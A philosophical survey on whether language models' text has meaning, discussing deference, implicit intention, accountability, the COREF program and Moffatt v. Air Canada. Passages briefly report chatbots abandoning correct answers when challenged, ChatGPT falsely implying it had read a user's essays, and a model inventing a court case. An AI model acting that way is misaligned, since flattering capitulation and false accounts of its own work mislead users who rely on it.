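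Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, thinks that philosophers have been applying the wrong sort of theory. Many of them ask whether a model meets the conditions for having contentful mental states, and conclude that its text is meaningless if it doesn't. Grindrod prefers theories of how language gets its content, such as Evans's account of naming practices and Ruth Millikan's theory, which explains meaning by a sign's function. He argues that linguistic meaning, unlike mental content, depends on a language that already exists. People may have needed intentions to set up English, but a later user might be able to draw on it without such intentions.

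Hattiangadi and Schoubye would presumably reply that an existing language can't give this string its meaning unless something ties the string to that language. But the string's origin in English text might do that, as it does for a photocopy. Kripke's aardvark is the best evidence that origin isn't enough, and in that case a speaker deliberately gives the name a new use. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's first premise is therefore less secure for a system that makes no such decisions than for Sita.

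### What an implicit intention is

People rarely think about conventions when they talk, and a child can use words well without having the concept of a convention. Hattiangadi and Schoubye therefore require only that a speaker have implicit intentions, not explicit ones that she could put into words. They define an implicit attitude as one that stores information without using concepts, may be impossible to express, and shows itself in behaviour.

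An implicit belief consists of internal units that correspond to the parts of some system, much as marks on a map correspond to places, and whose properties vary systematically with the properties of those parts. (They cite later work by Burge on maps and pictures.) Sita's implicit beliefs about English consist in her having a concept for each expression she understands, including two for "bat". An implicit intention is a connection from an internal representation to behaviour. If a thought containing her concept of the animal leads Sita to say "A bat is stuck in the window", this connection is her intention to talk about the animal.

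By this standard, deferring to somebody takes very little. In Hattiangadi and Schoubye's version of the story about Luke, a student called Lucy reads about Peano on a web page. Lucy defers to the page's author because she acquired a concept of Peano by reading the page and is disposed to use the name to express thoughts that contain this concept. If she later names her aardvark "Peano", she forms a new concept, which explains her new use of the name. This account replaces Kripke's act of deferring with a mental state that has the right origin and effects, and it doesn't mention any decision to follow the author.

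Even so, Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that models can't have implicit intentions. They give five reasons:

- The program that cuts text into tokens chooses pieces by how often they occur. It will include "ee" and "ea" because they are frequent in English, but these are not units of meaning, so the model loses information about which units are.
- Each token has one number and one vector. The vector for "bat" is the same whether the word stands for an animal or a piece of equipment.
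- Developers train the same type of network on images, proteins and brain scans. Nothing tells a network that its vectors encode language rather than, say, the brain activity of a fish.
- Training rewards the network for predicting tokens. If it has any implicit beliefs, they are about which tokens tend to occur together, and if it has any intentions, they are intentions to predict tokens.
- A model doesn't answer questions as people do. If someone asks Sita how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University, she works out which places the names stand for, remembers that the F train goes from Roosevelt Avenue to West 4th Street, and says so because she wants to answer. A model calculates a probability for each possible next token and picks one partly at random, so it may give incompatible answers to the same question.

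In *Conversations with Chatbots*, Connolly reaches a similar view by considering how chatbots are designed. He says that they are complex machines for calculating probabilities, and that describing them at this level as having intentions would be as unwarranted as saying that an equation has them. But he finds this hard to reconcile with how well they converse. On the standard theory of hints, developed from Paul Grice's work, a listener understands a hint by working out what the speaker believes, and chatbots appear to cope with some hints. A description of a human brain in terms of nerve cells wouldn't mention intentions either, and Connolly acknowledges that his argument from design might beg the question against people who think that minds are computational.

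### Pretending that the text means something

If a model's text is meaningless, Hattiangadi and Schoubye have to explain why it seems meaningful. Suppose Sita comes across a trail left by an ant that happens to look like "A bat is stuck in the window". She will automatically read it as being about an animal or a piece of sports equipment, depending on which comes to mind. In effect, she pretends that a competent speaker of English wrote it, and this pretence gives the text its ersatz meaning. If pressed, she will agree that the trail means nothing.

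The pretence can be useful. When a user asks whether any mammals can fly, and a chatbot prints "Yes, a bat is a mammal and it has the ability to fly", it makes sense to read "bat" as the animal, because this fits the question and is more likely to teach the user something. On Hattiangadi and Schoubye's view, a user who reads it as sports equipment has chosen a less useful interpretation but hasn't misunderstood the chatbot, since its output has no meaning. They add that a meaningless output can't be testimony, which leaves a puzzle about how people gain knowledge from it.

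Mallory's fictionalism about chatbots resembles this view but gives a more developed account of the pretence. His main example is ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements into questions. Its inventor, Joseph Weizenbaum, reported that his secretary, who had watched him build it, asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. Weizenbaum took this as evidence of delusion. Mallory thinks it more likely that she was playing along with a character and wanted privacy. If she had believed the program was a person, she would presumably have worried about switching the computer off at night.

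Mallory extends the idea to pocket calculators, whose displays involve no intention to communicate. We treat the marks on its screen as numerals and the calculator as answering our questions, and we learn from it because its outputs reliably correspond to the results of real sums. This also explains why a chatbot is worth consulting and a Ouija board isn't. A model can be reliable in this way whether or not its text means anything, so the usefulness of chatbots doesn't refute Hattiangadi and Schoubye.

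The harder question is whether people are pretending. Sita admits that the ant's trail means nothing. But according to Stone and Stojnić, most ordinary users, and engineers too, think it trivially true that Claude's sentence "Madrid is the capital of Spain" has its ordinary meaning. Many of them will stand by that if pressed. Mallory accepts that some users are mistaken about what they are dealing with, but a user can know that she is talking to a program and still think its sentence about Madrid is true. She might be wrong, but it is hard to describe her as pretending.

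### The lightweight intention

Mandelkern and Linzen accept that reference might require some intention, and ask how much. They first deny that a speaker must intend to refer to whatever matches her main beliefs about a thing. Luke's main belief about Peano is true of Gödel, but Luke still refers to Peano when he uses the name.

A more plausible requirement is that the speaker intends her word to refer to whatever its history in her community determines. This extends Kripke's condition to a whole community. Hardly anyone would meet it if it required thinking about reference and communities, so Mandelkern and Linzen suggest that the speaker needs only an implicit representation of herself as belonging to a community of speakers, and an implicit intention to refer in conformity with it. A child can have both without being able to explain reference. Luke meets this condition and ants don't,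 but models are a much harder case. One might deny that models meet it on the grounds that intending requires consciousness, an understanding of other minds, or goals of one's own. Mandelkern and Linzen leave this open but warn against holding models to a higher standard than we hold children.

The warning applies fairly to anyone who requires reflection, but Hattiangadi and Schoubye don't. The implicit attitudes they require are about as undemanding as Mandelkern and Linzen's, and they argue that models lack even these. They also object that a general intention to conform would not be enough, because Sita can conform to English whichever kind of bat she means. This seems right, although Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the surrounding words and the network's internal states can settle which sense a word has.

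The comparison with children also has a limit. We readily say that a two-year-old refers to dogs partly because we already know that she wants things from the people she talks to and notices when they don't understand. Her intention to use "dog" as they do is a small addition to the many intentions she already has, whereas a model's lightweight intention might have to be its first.

### Testing the technical claims

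Most of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's second premise rests on claims about how networks work, and several of these are weaker than they look. Tokens aren't units of meaning, but the procedure that cuts text into tokens normally gives common words such as "how" and "bat" a token each, and a program can turn the tokens back into exactly the original text. Human readers start from letters, which aren't units of meaning either, and infants start from a stream of sound with few gaps between words. In each case, the learner has to recover the meaningful units from something else.

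The point about fish brains concerns a type of network, but a trained network produces the text, and one trained on English has very different parameters from one trained on proteins. Hattiangadi and Schoubye might insist that the trained network still doesn't know that its vectors encode language, but by their own account a child doesn't need to know what a convention is.

Their description of training is out of date in one respect. They say that further training works much like the first stage, with the model predicting the right continuation. That is true of training on sample conversations, but in training on ratings or checkable tasks there is no correct next token to match. This doesn't show that the network acquires intentions, but it does mean that chatbots are no longer trained only to predict tokens.

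A network trained only to predict tokens might represent more than tokens in order to predict them well. Mandelkern and Linzen cite Jacob Andreas, who argued in 2022 that models learn to represent the communicative intentions of the people whose text they predict. But representing an intention isn't the same as having it, since novelists can represent their characters' intentions without sharing them.

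A better objection is that models choose tokens randomly. If a model sometimes tells people to take the F train and sometimes another line, it may have had no particular route in mind before it started answering. People also start sentences before they know how they will end. But a person who gives two incompatible answers on the same day has usually changed her mind or forgotten something, and a model may have done neither.

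The mistake about "bat" matters most. As with "Muhammad", later layers change the word's fixed vector to suit the surrounding text. Something in the network distinguishes the two senses, because a chatbot translating into French will use *chauve-souris* in a sentence about caves and *batte* in one about cricket.

Researchers had evidence of this well before ChatGPT. Mandelkern and Linzen cite the 2019 study of BERT by Coenen and colleagues, and a 2021 paper in which Aina Garí Soler and Marianna Apidianaki used BERT's vectors to tell how many senses a word has and how cleanly they divide. In *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) used words with several meanings to test sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's internal vectors as combinations of simpler features, ideally with one meaning each.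 They found that the deeper layers, and the part of the network that draws information from other tokens, help to distinguish a word's meanings, as one would expect if the input vector is ambiguous and later processing resolves the ambiguity.

However, BERT uses the words on both sides of "bat", while a chatbot's network uses only the text before it. If a base model began a text with "A bat is stuck in the window", only "A" would have come before "bat". Perhaps nothing had settled the word's meaning at that point, so Hattiangadi and Schoubye could be right about this sentence. In the answer about flying mammals, the network also has the user's question as context.

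A vector that separates two senses of a word after the network has read it shows something about how the network processes text, but an implicit intention, as Hattiangadi and Schoubye define it, has to explain why the speaker produced the word. To test for such an intention, researchers would need to find an internal state that is present before the output, change it, and see whether the output changes accordingly.

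In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic describe experiments of this kind on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model the company released in 2024. They gave the model the first line of a rhyming couplet, which ended in "grab it". Features associated with "rabbit" were active before the model started the second line, which it ended with "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed those features, it wrote a different line ending in "habit". They also asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Many of the same features for smallness and for opposites were active in all three, and the model answered in the language of the question. However, the researchers studied the model partly through a simpler substitute, and said they got a satisfying picture for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

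The couplet shows that a state inside a model can select a word several steps ahead and explain the text that follows. Since the model needed a rhyme, this state might represent the word "rabbit" and have little to do with the animal. The result about "small" is better evidence of something like a concept, because the same features contribute to quite different words. Together, the two results make it hard to maintain that a model has only correlations between tokens to draw on when it writes.

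Whether this meets Hattiangadi and Schoubye's definition depends on what counts as an internal representation. The experiments support the causal part of the definition, that an internal state leads to the words, but the state must also stand for something, such as rabbits or smallness. Mallory warns that what a network represents doesn't settle whether its text has meaning, just as a parrot's brain can represent things without its speech having any content. But what a parrot's brain represents presumably has little effect on which words it repeats. If a model's states have content and produce its words, then by Hattiangadi and Schoubye's standard the model differs from the parrot.

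They deny that the states have content because anyone could interpret a set of vectors in infinitely many ways. The same is true of the activity in Sita's brain, yet they say that one of her concepts means the animal, without explaining what makes it so. If the explanation is that she has seen bats, then Lucy's concept of Peano needs a different one, and they accept that Lucy can acquire that concept by reading a web page. They therefore need a reason why a network couldn't acquire it by training on the same page. Their technical claims were meant to provide that reason. Without the mistaken claims, they are left mainly with the complaint that nobody has explained how a network could acquire a concept from text.

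## The view that deference needs standing and accountability

Some philosophers would deny that a chatbot follows the community's usage even if it had every internal state that Hattiangadi and Schoubye ask for, because nobody can hold it accountable for what it says. On this view, following a community's usage consists in being answerable to other speakers, who can correct you, expect you to withdraw a false statement, and blame you if you knew better. When Burge's doctor corrects the patient, for example, the patient accepts that the correction applies to him and takes his claim back. Holding someone answerable only makes sense if they have a certain standing among the speakers, and it is hard to see how a language model could have it.

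### Commitments and caring

The American philosopher Robert Brandom built a theory of meaning on this idea. In his terms, to assert something is to undertake a commitment, and a speaker is entitled to that commitment if she can give reasons for it. If you tell a friend that the bank is open on Sundays, you commit yourself to that claim. Your friend may ask how you know, and may repeat the claim on your authority. If you turn out to have no reason for it, you should take it back. Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, stresses that you owe this to your friend and not to people in general, so normally only your friend can complain.

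Brandom explains a sentence's meaning by the commitments that go with it and the reasons that count for or against it. This resembles Piantadosi and Hill's conceptual role semantics, except that the connections hold between speakers as well as within each one. The account fits Burge's patient, who commits himself to having an inflamed joint in his thigh by saying that he has arthritis there, although he would deny having one if the doctor asked. The doctor can hold him to this commitment because the consequences of using a public word don't depend on which ones the speaker has in mind.

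John Haugeland, another American philosopher, thought the trouble with machines was that nothing matters to them. Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, quotes his remark that "computers don't give a damn". A doctor who cares whether a patient has arthritis will be troubled by a test result that doesn't fit and will look again.

Caring and accountability don't always occur together. A swindler who cares about nobody still breaks his promise if he doesn't pay. A small child may care a great deal about getting a word right long before anyone holds her to what she says.

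### A program that ignored corrections

DeVault, Oved and Stone (2006), in *Societal Grounding is Essential to Meaningful Language Use*, tried to design a machine around the idea of answerability. Their program, COREF, talked with a person to get them to pick out a solid rectangle from four shapes on a screen. COREF counted a rectangle as square if its length divided by its width was at most 1 plus a small tolerance. Any system that measures shapes needs some tolerance, but COREF's led it to count a shape that wasn't square as square.

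COREF said "it's a square". The user asked whether COREF meant a rectangle, and it said no. After some more confusion, the user said there was no square. COREF couldn't interpret this, so it ignored the remark and said the square was solid.

DeVault and colleagues think COREF didn't mean square by "square". In asking why, they adopt the rule that we shouldn't deny meaning to a machine on grounds that would also deny it to people. COREF's definition was inaccurate, but people have inaccurate definitions too. It might fail to recognise squares reliably, but Putnam couldn't recognise elms. It had never perceived a square, but a person who has never seen an elm can still ask whether a tree is one.

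They conclude that COREF lacked a commitment to keeping its use of the word in line with other people's. They call this kind of coordination societal grounding, and it has two conditions:

- The speaker's internal symbol must mean the thing, either because the speaker has linked it to the thing through perception or because the speaker uses it for what somebody else meant by a word.
- The speaker must keep using the symbol to interpret what other people say and what she perceives, and must reconcile credible new evidence with her own beliefs and ways of recognising the thing.

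For example, suppose someone thinks there is a 93% chance that an elm is no more than 30 metres tall. If a local expert tells her that a 32.7-metre tree is an elm, she should revise her estimate.

DeVault and colleagues then imagine an improved COREF. The conversation is the same until the user says that there is no square. This time COREF asks, "isn't the solid one a square?", learns that it isn't, and adjusts its tolerance. DeVault and colleagues say that this version could have meant square all along, even while it was wrong about which shapes are square. So the two versions mean different things by their first sentence, although their conversations only diverge later. This is less strange than it sounds, because Burge's patient could have died before the doctor replied, and his readiness to accept correction would still have to count.

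The account has more trouble with a stubborn patient. If he tells the doctor that she is talking nonsense and goes on complaining of arthritis in his thigh, most people would say that he is still wrong about arthritis. It would be odd if refusing to listen made his statement no longer false. DeVault and colleagues could answer that he at least understands that the doctor disagrees with him, whereas COREF didn't process the remark. But then the commitment they require is weaker than a commitment to revise one's beliefs.

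Recent chatbots would handle the conversation about the square much better than COREF did. Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, describes a chatbot that gives Sydney as the capital of Australia and, when the user corrects it, apologises and switches to Canberra, but might make the same mistake in a new conversation. Failing to retain the correction doesn't seem decisive, because a patient with amnesia might accept the doctor's correction and forget it by the morning, and we wouldn't deny that he had meant arthritis.

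A more serious difficulty is that many chatbots switch to inaccurate information when a user challenges a correct answer, according to research cited by Stone and Stojnić. A system that stops calling something "square" whenever someone objects is following the latest speaker, who may be mistaken about how the community uses the word.

Stone's 2026 paper with Stojnić treats a chatbot's text as meaningful without any such commitment, which looks like a reversal of his position in 2006. Part of the difference is that the 2006 paper is about what COREF means by "square", while Stone and Stojnić consider only Claude's sentence about Madrid and set aside whether Claude means anything by it. One could therefore hold that "it's a square" was a false English sentence and that COREF meant nothing by it.

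But DeVault and colleagues also say that ascribing public meanings to a system's words lets us say whether it is right or wrong, and they offer societal grounding as the justification for ascribing them. Stone and Stojnić think we can call ChatGPT's statements false without societal grounding. The papers do conflict on this point, and Stone and Stojnić seem right. The user who told COREF that there was no square was already treating its statement as false.

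### An argument from respect

Almotahari develops Haugeland's complaint into an argument about respect. He takes the notion from the philosopher Stephen Darwall, for whom respecting something means being disposed to give it due weight in deciding what to do, and to act accordingly. In this sense a boxer can respect an opponent's left hook. Discursive respect is giving due weight to what your partner in a conversation wants from it, which often means telling them something relevant, informative and true. The argument runs:

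1. A cooperative speaker must have discursive respect.
2. Present-day language models are incapable of discursive respect.
3. So they are incapable of cooperative speech.
4. To make an assertion, one must be able to pass on knowledge in the way that the best examples of assertion do.
5. Passing on knowledge in that way requires the ability to speak cooperatively.
6. So present-day language models can't make assertions.

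Given what he means by the terms, the first step is hard to dispute. The second looks doubtful, since developers train chatbots to work out what users want and supply it. Almotahari answers that we also say a thermostat "thinks" the room is cold, so ordinary descriptions prove little. He proposes a different test, based on the principle that respect within a joint activity calls for respect in return, because otherwise one party is mooching off the other. If you ask a lost stranger at a station whether she needs help and then leave in the middle of her answer, you have treated her badly. But if you close the tab while a chatbot is replying, you owe it nothing. Almotahari infers that the chatbot had no respect for you, since otherwise you would owe it some.

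The fact that we can close a tab without wronging a chatbot is weak evidence that it isn't cooperating. If a volunteer on a telephone information line tells callers to hang up whenever they like, a caller who hangs up mid-sentence wrongs nobody, even though the volunteer was cooperating. Almotahari could use mockery as his example instead, since it also seems impossible to wrong a chatbot by mocking it. He suggests that this is because disrespect can't harm a chatbot or make it "feel small". But if we owe chatbots nothing because nothing can harm them, we would owe them nothing however well they took account of our aims. Our owing them nothing therefore shows at most that they aren't vulnerable. It leaves open whether they can do the part of respect that makes a conversation succeed.

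Almotahari also points out that training rewards plausible continuations whether or not they are true. This describes base models better than recent chatbots. Training on tasks with checkable answers may make a chatbot more accurate, but that wouldn't show that the chatbot cares about accuracy.

The fourth and fifth steps concern assertion. Almotahari reserves the term for giving somebody your word, though he allows that we also use it for any statement. He accepts that people can learn things from chatbots, perhaps as monkeys learn from one another's calls. Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller had objected that if an airport employee's announcement is an assertion, the same announcement from a computer must be one too, because passengers learn from both in the same way. Almotahari replies that we trust a cooperative speaker partly because we take her to be trying to get things right for us. This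 is plausible for a friend's advice but less so for an announced gate change, and he sets aside announcements that an employee makes mindlessly.

Almotahari extends the argument from what models do with words to whether they know what the words mean, using an idea from the philosopher Michael Dummett. Someone who can tell which final positions in chess are wins, but doesn't know that players try to reach them, doesn't have the concept of winning. Similarly, someone who could sort English sentences into true and false, but didn't know that speakers aim to assert the true ones, wouldn't have the concept of truth. Almotahari thinks that guiding one's statements by truth in this way amounts to discursive respect. On his view, models can't have discursive respect, so they don't understand what it is for an English sentence to be true, and he asks how they could then know what the sentence means.

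This is the weakest step. A swindler who has never been capable of respecting anyone knows exactly what it is for "the cheque is in the post" to be true, which is why he can lie convincingly. Almotahari allows that people can know how to do something while being unable to do it, like a violinist with an injured hand. He says that in such cases removing an obstacle would restore the ability, whereas a model would need to gain something new. But the swindler would also need to gain something new, concern for other people. Almotahari describes his argument as raising a doubt, not settling the matter, and thinks it is compatible with models having beliefs about the world.

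In two footnotes, Almotahari applies his conclusion to Burge. He agrees that Burge's patient can think about arthritis because the patient belongs to the community. He considers it a platitude that belonging to a linguistic community enables people to speak cooperatively with its other members. Since models can't speak cooperatively, he concludes that they don't belong, contrary to what Mandelkern and Linzen suggest. But he also says that conversations with very young children aren't cooperative in his sense, and these children surely belong to a linguistic community. So he needs some other reason to exclude models.

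### Letting someone else answer

If a model can't be held accountable for its words, perhaps the people who make or operate it can. Löhr quotes the philosopher Philip Nickel, who wrote in 2013 that it is "absurd" to hold a computer accountable for a promise or assertion, and that responsibility lies with people, companies, or nobody. Mitchell Green and Jan Michel argued in 2022 that such systems perform speech acts on behalf of the engineers who designed them.

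Löhr also counts Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn among this proposal's defenders. The passage he quotes from them mainly explains why a chatbot can't itself be held accountable. A loss of credibility can penalize false assertions only if hearers keep track of a speaker's credibility, the speaker responds to this, and losing credibility is bad for the speaker. Butlin and Viebahn think the last condition fails for the chatbots they consider, because those systems have no interests. A company that sells a chatbot does have interests, so it could meet all three conditions.

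The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision from British Columbia, shows how the proposal can work in practice. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page stating that the airline didn't accept claims after travel. Moffatt booked two flights at full price and applied for the refund in time, but didn't get it.

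Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He wrote that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and that it made no difference whether information came from a chatbot or a static page. He found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. He ordered Air Canada to pay $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees, for a total of $812.02.

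The Civil Resolution Tribunal didn't ask whether the chatbot meant anything by its reply. The chatbot may not have been a language model, since Air Canada hadn't explained what kind of program it was. Rivers only had to read "within 90 days" in the ordinary way to find the reply inaccurate. It would be strange to think the words got this meaning from the airline's liability. If Air Canada had gone bankrupt the day before, Moffatt might have had nobody to claim from, but the reply would have been just as misleading. Anyone can also download some models and run them at home with no company behind the conversation, and their sentences don't seem to mean anything different there. Defenders of the proposal can accept this, because they are explaining who makes an assertion and needn't explain what its words mean.

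Löhr accepts the proposal for purchases. If you order chocolate through Amazon's assistant, Alexa, and receive socks, Amazon owes you an apology. But he objects to it for conversations with a more advanced assistant, an imaginary "Alexa 2.0" that keeps learning from its owner. It tells you that the sun is shining when it isn't, or promises to buy a product when it comes out and then doesn't. Amazon warned you that it would make mistakes while it learned, and its engineers couldn't have predicted or controlled this mistake, so resenting them seems pointless. A friend who told you something false would owe you, in particular, an apology or an excuse, but Amazon doesn't owe you one, and Alexa seems unable to owe you one.

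Löhr calls this a speech act responsibility gap. He thinks we must either broaden our notion of responsibility to cover some chatbots or conclude that they don't speak at all, which would leave us without words for what they do. He prefers to broaden the notion.

The Air Canada decision weakens one part of this objection. Löhr thinks the existing debate deals mainly with impersonal responsibility, whereas a speaker owes something to a particular hearer. But the Civil Resolution Tribunal found that Air Canada owed Moffatt, as a customer, a duty of care, so a company can have obligations to the particular person its chatbot addresses. That duty was only to take reasonable care, however. Moffatt's claim might have failed if the airline had tested the chatbot thoroughly and still missed the mistake. A friend who told you something false should correct it even if she had been careful.

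So there can be a gap in accountability, but it may not matter much. When a well-maintained station clock is wrong for once, nobody owes you an excuse, and we don't find this mysterious. Löhr thinks chatbots are different because we can't describe what they do without words like "promise" and "statement". But we also say that a printer "says" it is low on ink, without concluding that it owes us the truth.

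Chatbots do produce the words a person would use to take responsibility. After misleading Amanda Guinzburg about her essays, ChatGPT wrote that it owed her "a full, honest response", and then falsely implied that it had read some of them. In *Chatbot apologies*, Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz describe a user who told Microsoft's Copilot that one of its earlier answers had cost $130. Copilot said it was really sorry and wanted to help make things right. They argue that a chatbot cannot seriously apologize, because it lacks the standing to accept blame and cannot commit to not doing the same thing again.

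Magnus and colleagues also consider whether people could treat these apologies as make-believe, as Mallory suggests we treat a chatbot's statements. They point out that pretending a chatbot has made a statement can help you learn about the world, but pretending it has apologised only tells you about an imaginary character.

When a chatbot corrects its answer for Australia's capital from Sydney to Canberra, the user learns to stop relying on the first answer, even if the chatbot's apology is empty. So a chatbot can do the useful part of retracting a statement even though nobody can sensibly blame it.

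Sometimes the user is to blame. The blogger anotherpanacea, in *Denotation Without Answerability*, discusses a lawyer who cited a case in a court brief without checking it, when a language model had invented the case. She was answerable because she had presented the citation to the court, and because lawyers are supposed to read the cases they cite. The blogger concludes that a model's sentence can be a false claim about the world before any person has made herself answerable for it.

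### Speakers whom nobody blames

Young children are the main reason to doubt that words need an accountable speaker to be meaningful. Leighton mentions a two-year-old who says "want" while pointing at a cookie. If the same child points at a fox and says "dog", she says something false, though nobody would ask for her reasons or blame her. Some adults with severe intellectual disabilities may never be accountable for what they say, but when one of them asks for juice, the word "juice" has its ordinary meaning. Almotahari accepts that such speakers can pass on knowledge, and says only that they do it differently from the speakers in his best examples. This is consistent with their words having their ordinary meanings.

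Even if a child borrows her standing from the adults who correct her and treat her as someone who will eventually answer for herself, this doesn't explain the standing of an adult who never will. Correction probably helps explain how children come to use "dog" as other people do. If that is its role, the people who rate a chatbot's answers may be doing something similar, and accountability would be one way of keeping speakers' usage consistent with the community's rather than a condition for using its words.

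So accountability may be necessary for assertions and promises without being necessary for content. This reply works better against Brandom's requirement than against Haugeland's, because two-year-olds do care about things. The child wants the cookie and may be upset if she gets something else. Her case shows that a speaker with desires can use words with their ordinary meanings without being accountable for them, but not that a system without desires can.

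### Leighton's frameworks

Leighton distinguishes being sensitive to norms from being responsible to them. A system is norm-sensitive if it adjusts when it breaks the rules of a practice. For example, a user might ask a chatbot what Paris is known for, get an answer about the Louvre, and explain that she meant Paris, Texas. The chatbot will then describe that town's replica of the Eiffel Tower instead. A system is norm-responsible only if it recognises the rules as binding on itself and treats its statements as its own.

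Leighton thinks models lack this even when they write out their reasoning or store memories between conversations. A model may reason its way to one answer to a moral dilemma today and the opposite answer tomorrow, with no pressure to reconcile them. People can be inconsistent too, but they usually feel some need to explain themselves when they find out. Responsibility for the model's text therefore falls on its developers, the organisations that deploy it, and its users.

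On Leighton's view, whether models genuinely use language depends on the framework one chooses. Followers of Grice explain meaning by a speaker's intention that her audience recognise what she is trying to get across, so they will say models don't genuinely use language. Causal theories may support either answer, depending on whether reference can pass through training text. Theories based on biological functions also leave room for disagreement, because a model has a designed function but no evolutionary one. A pragmatist, who explains meaning by social practice, can say models take part in language without being responsible speakers. Leighton recommends asking in what sense models take part, and for what purpose, instead of whether they really speak.

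This is sensible advice for someone deciding whether to rely on a chatbot or who should be liable for its mistakes. But the frameworks are also theories of human speech, so human examples can count against them. A theory that made accountability necessary for meaning would have trouble explaining how the two-year-old's words have meaning, whatever it implied about chatbots. So some frameworks can be better than others, even when the verdict depends on which one we use.

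Leighton's own starting point isn't neutral either. Leighton assumes that a sentence is about the world if people are entitled to treat it that way, within a practice in which they can challenge it and must withdraw it if the evidence goes against it. If someone says that the train leaves at 3 p.m., others can check the timetable. Such checks make the practice answerable, whether or not the individual speaker is. This view fits the Air Canada case well, since Moffatt, the airline and the tribunal could all compare the chatbot's reply with the fare rules, although the chatbot itself wasn't accountable for it.

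Hattiangadi and Schoubye would object that these people were only treating the reply as meaningful. Another objection is that to check the sentence about the train against the timetable, people must already know what would make it false, so the checking seems to depend on the sentence's content and not the reverse. A pragmatist will answer that having that content just is being open to that sort of check. Burge's example gives this answer some support, since the sentence about the thigh fails the check in one of his communities and passes it in the other.

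## Does sharing a concept require deference at all?

The community Burge's patient belongs to determines which standard his sentence about the thigh has to meet. Many philosophers think he must also defer to the people around him for that standard to apply, but Cappelen and Deutsch disagree. If they are right, a model's words could mean what ours do even if the model can't intend to defer to anyone.

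### The two requirements

Cappelen and Deutsch argue against two requirements. The first is deference to experts, the view that ordinary speakers can use some words competently only if they defer to experts, and that this deference gives them the same contents as the experts and one another. The second is deference to the community, the view that a speaker must intend to use a word with the meaning it has in the language. Kripke's condition on learning a name is one version. In a more general version, the speaker can form this intention at any time, and it concerns the language as a whole.

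Under both requirements, everyone who shares a reference must share a certain state of mind. Cappelen and Deutsch find this odd because Kripke argued that people can all refer to Gödel without sharing any particular belief about him. They think externalists who require a shared attitude instead of shared beliefs have kept part of the view they meant to reject.

"Deference" can mean two things here. Epistemic deference is believing what better-informed people say about a subject, and nobody disputes that this is a sensible way to learn. Semantic deference is letting your word mean whatever others mean by it, which Cappelen and Deutsch express roughly as "I want to refer to whatever the experts refer to". A patient who trusts a rheumatologist in Shanghai through an interpreter defers to her about the disease but not about the English word. A patient who thinks his doctors are wrong about the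 causes of arthritis may still mean by the word what they mean, and he has to if he wants to contradict them. Burge's story doesn't separate the two kinds of deference, because the doctor's correction is about the disease and also follows from the definition of the word.

### Who are the experts?

Anyone who thinks that sharing a concept requires deference to experts has to say who the experts are. Rheumatologists who speak only Mandarin know a lot about arthritis, but they may never have heard the word "arthritis", so it is hard to see how they could influence its meaning. A linguist might know the word's etymology and pronunciation but be as confused about the disease as any layperson. The obvious candidates are people who know both the word and the disease, such as ordinary English-speaking doctors.

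Cappelen and Deutsch object that knowing a disease and using its English name correctly are separate skills. They imagine a world authority on arthritis whose first language is Mandarin and who wrongly thinks that the English word also covers rheumatoid conditions outside the joints. She would have no special say over what English speakers mean. The leading English-speaking specialists might also use a Latin term for the disease and be careless with "arthritis". Cappelen and Deutsch suspect that defenders of the deference requirement are really thinking of experts who use the word with its correct English meaning. But then the experts can't be the ones who determine that meaning.

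This is a good objection to the idea that medical knowledge by itself gives someone authority over a word, but a less convincing one to the idea that some speakers' usage counts for more than others'. One confused authority wouldn't change the meaning of "arthritis", but if all the specialists used the word carelessly for long enough, it might well come to cover ailments of the thigh. The community would then be much like Burge's altered one, where he allows that another term, which few laypeople use, may apply specifically to arthritis.

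Defenders could also say that something other than deference fixes the reference of the experts' word, and that deference only passes that reference on to the rest of us. They would still have to say whose usage counts. A character in the philosophical dialogue *Disagreement and Deference* (2003) says that people have to work out whom to defer to through critical exchange. That may be how people come to trust doctors rather than faith healers. But they can use the word "arthritis" while they are still arguing about whom to trust, so its reference can't depend on their settling the argument.

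### Speakers who don't defer

Cappelen and Deutsch also give several counterexamples, modelled on Kripke's cases of people who refer to Gödel despite being ignorant or mistaken about him. In each, a speaker is supposed to use a word with its ordinary reference without deferring. Some of these speakers may defer without believing that they do.

The first group thinks that religious gurus, not doctors, are the experts on arthritis, perhaps because they believe gurus have mystical insight. These people surely still use "arthritis" to refer to arthritis, even though they defer to the wrong people. A defender of the deference requirement could say that they want to mean whatever the real experts mean, just as Kripke's speaker refers to the orator Cicero despite being wrong about who taught him the name. This reply is less plausible for people who are also wrong about what makes someone an expert.

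Other speakers identify the right experts but have false ideas about deference. One thinks it requires endorsing an expert's view, and another thinks that saying "yes" to the expert is enough. Cappelen and Deutsch admit that they don't know what deference is either. The speakers' mistakes alone aren't a problem for the requirement, since someone with a false theory of walking can still walk. They matter only if the speaker also fails to defer.

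People talk about who is tall even though nobody is an expert on tallness. Cappelen and Deutsch add that Cappelen was once on a flight with all the world's experts on quotation. If the plane had crashed, everyone else could still have used the word "quotation", with no experts left to defer to. A defender of the deference requirement can exempt "tall", because the requirement is only supposed to cover some words, but the plane case is harder to answer. The best reply is probably that the experts had already fixed the word's reference. That concedes that a word can keep its reference when its users no longer defer to any living expert.

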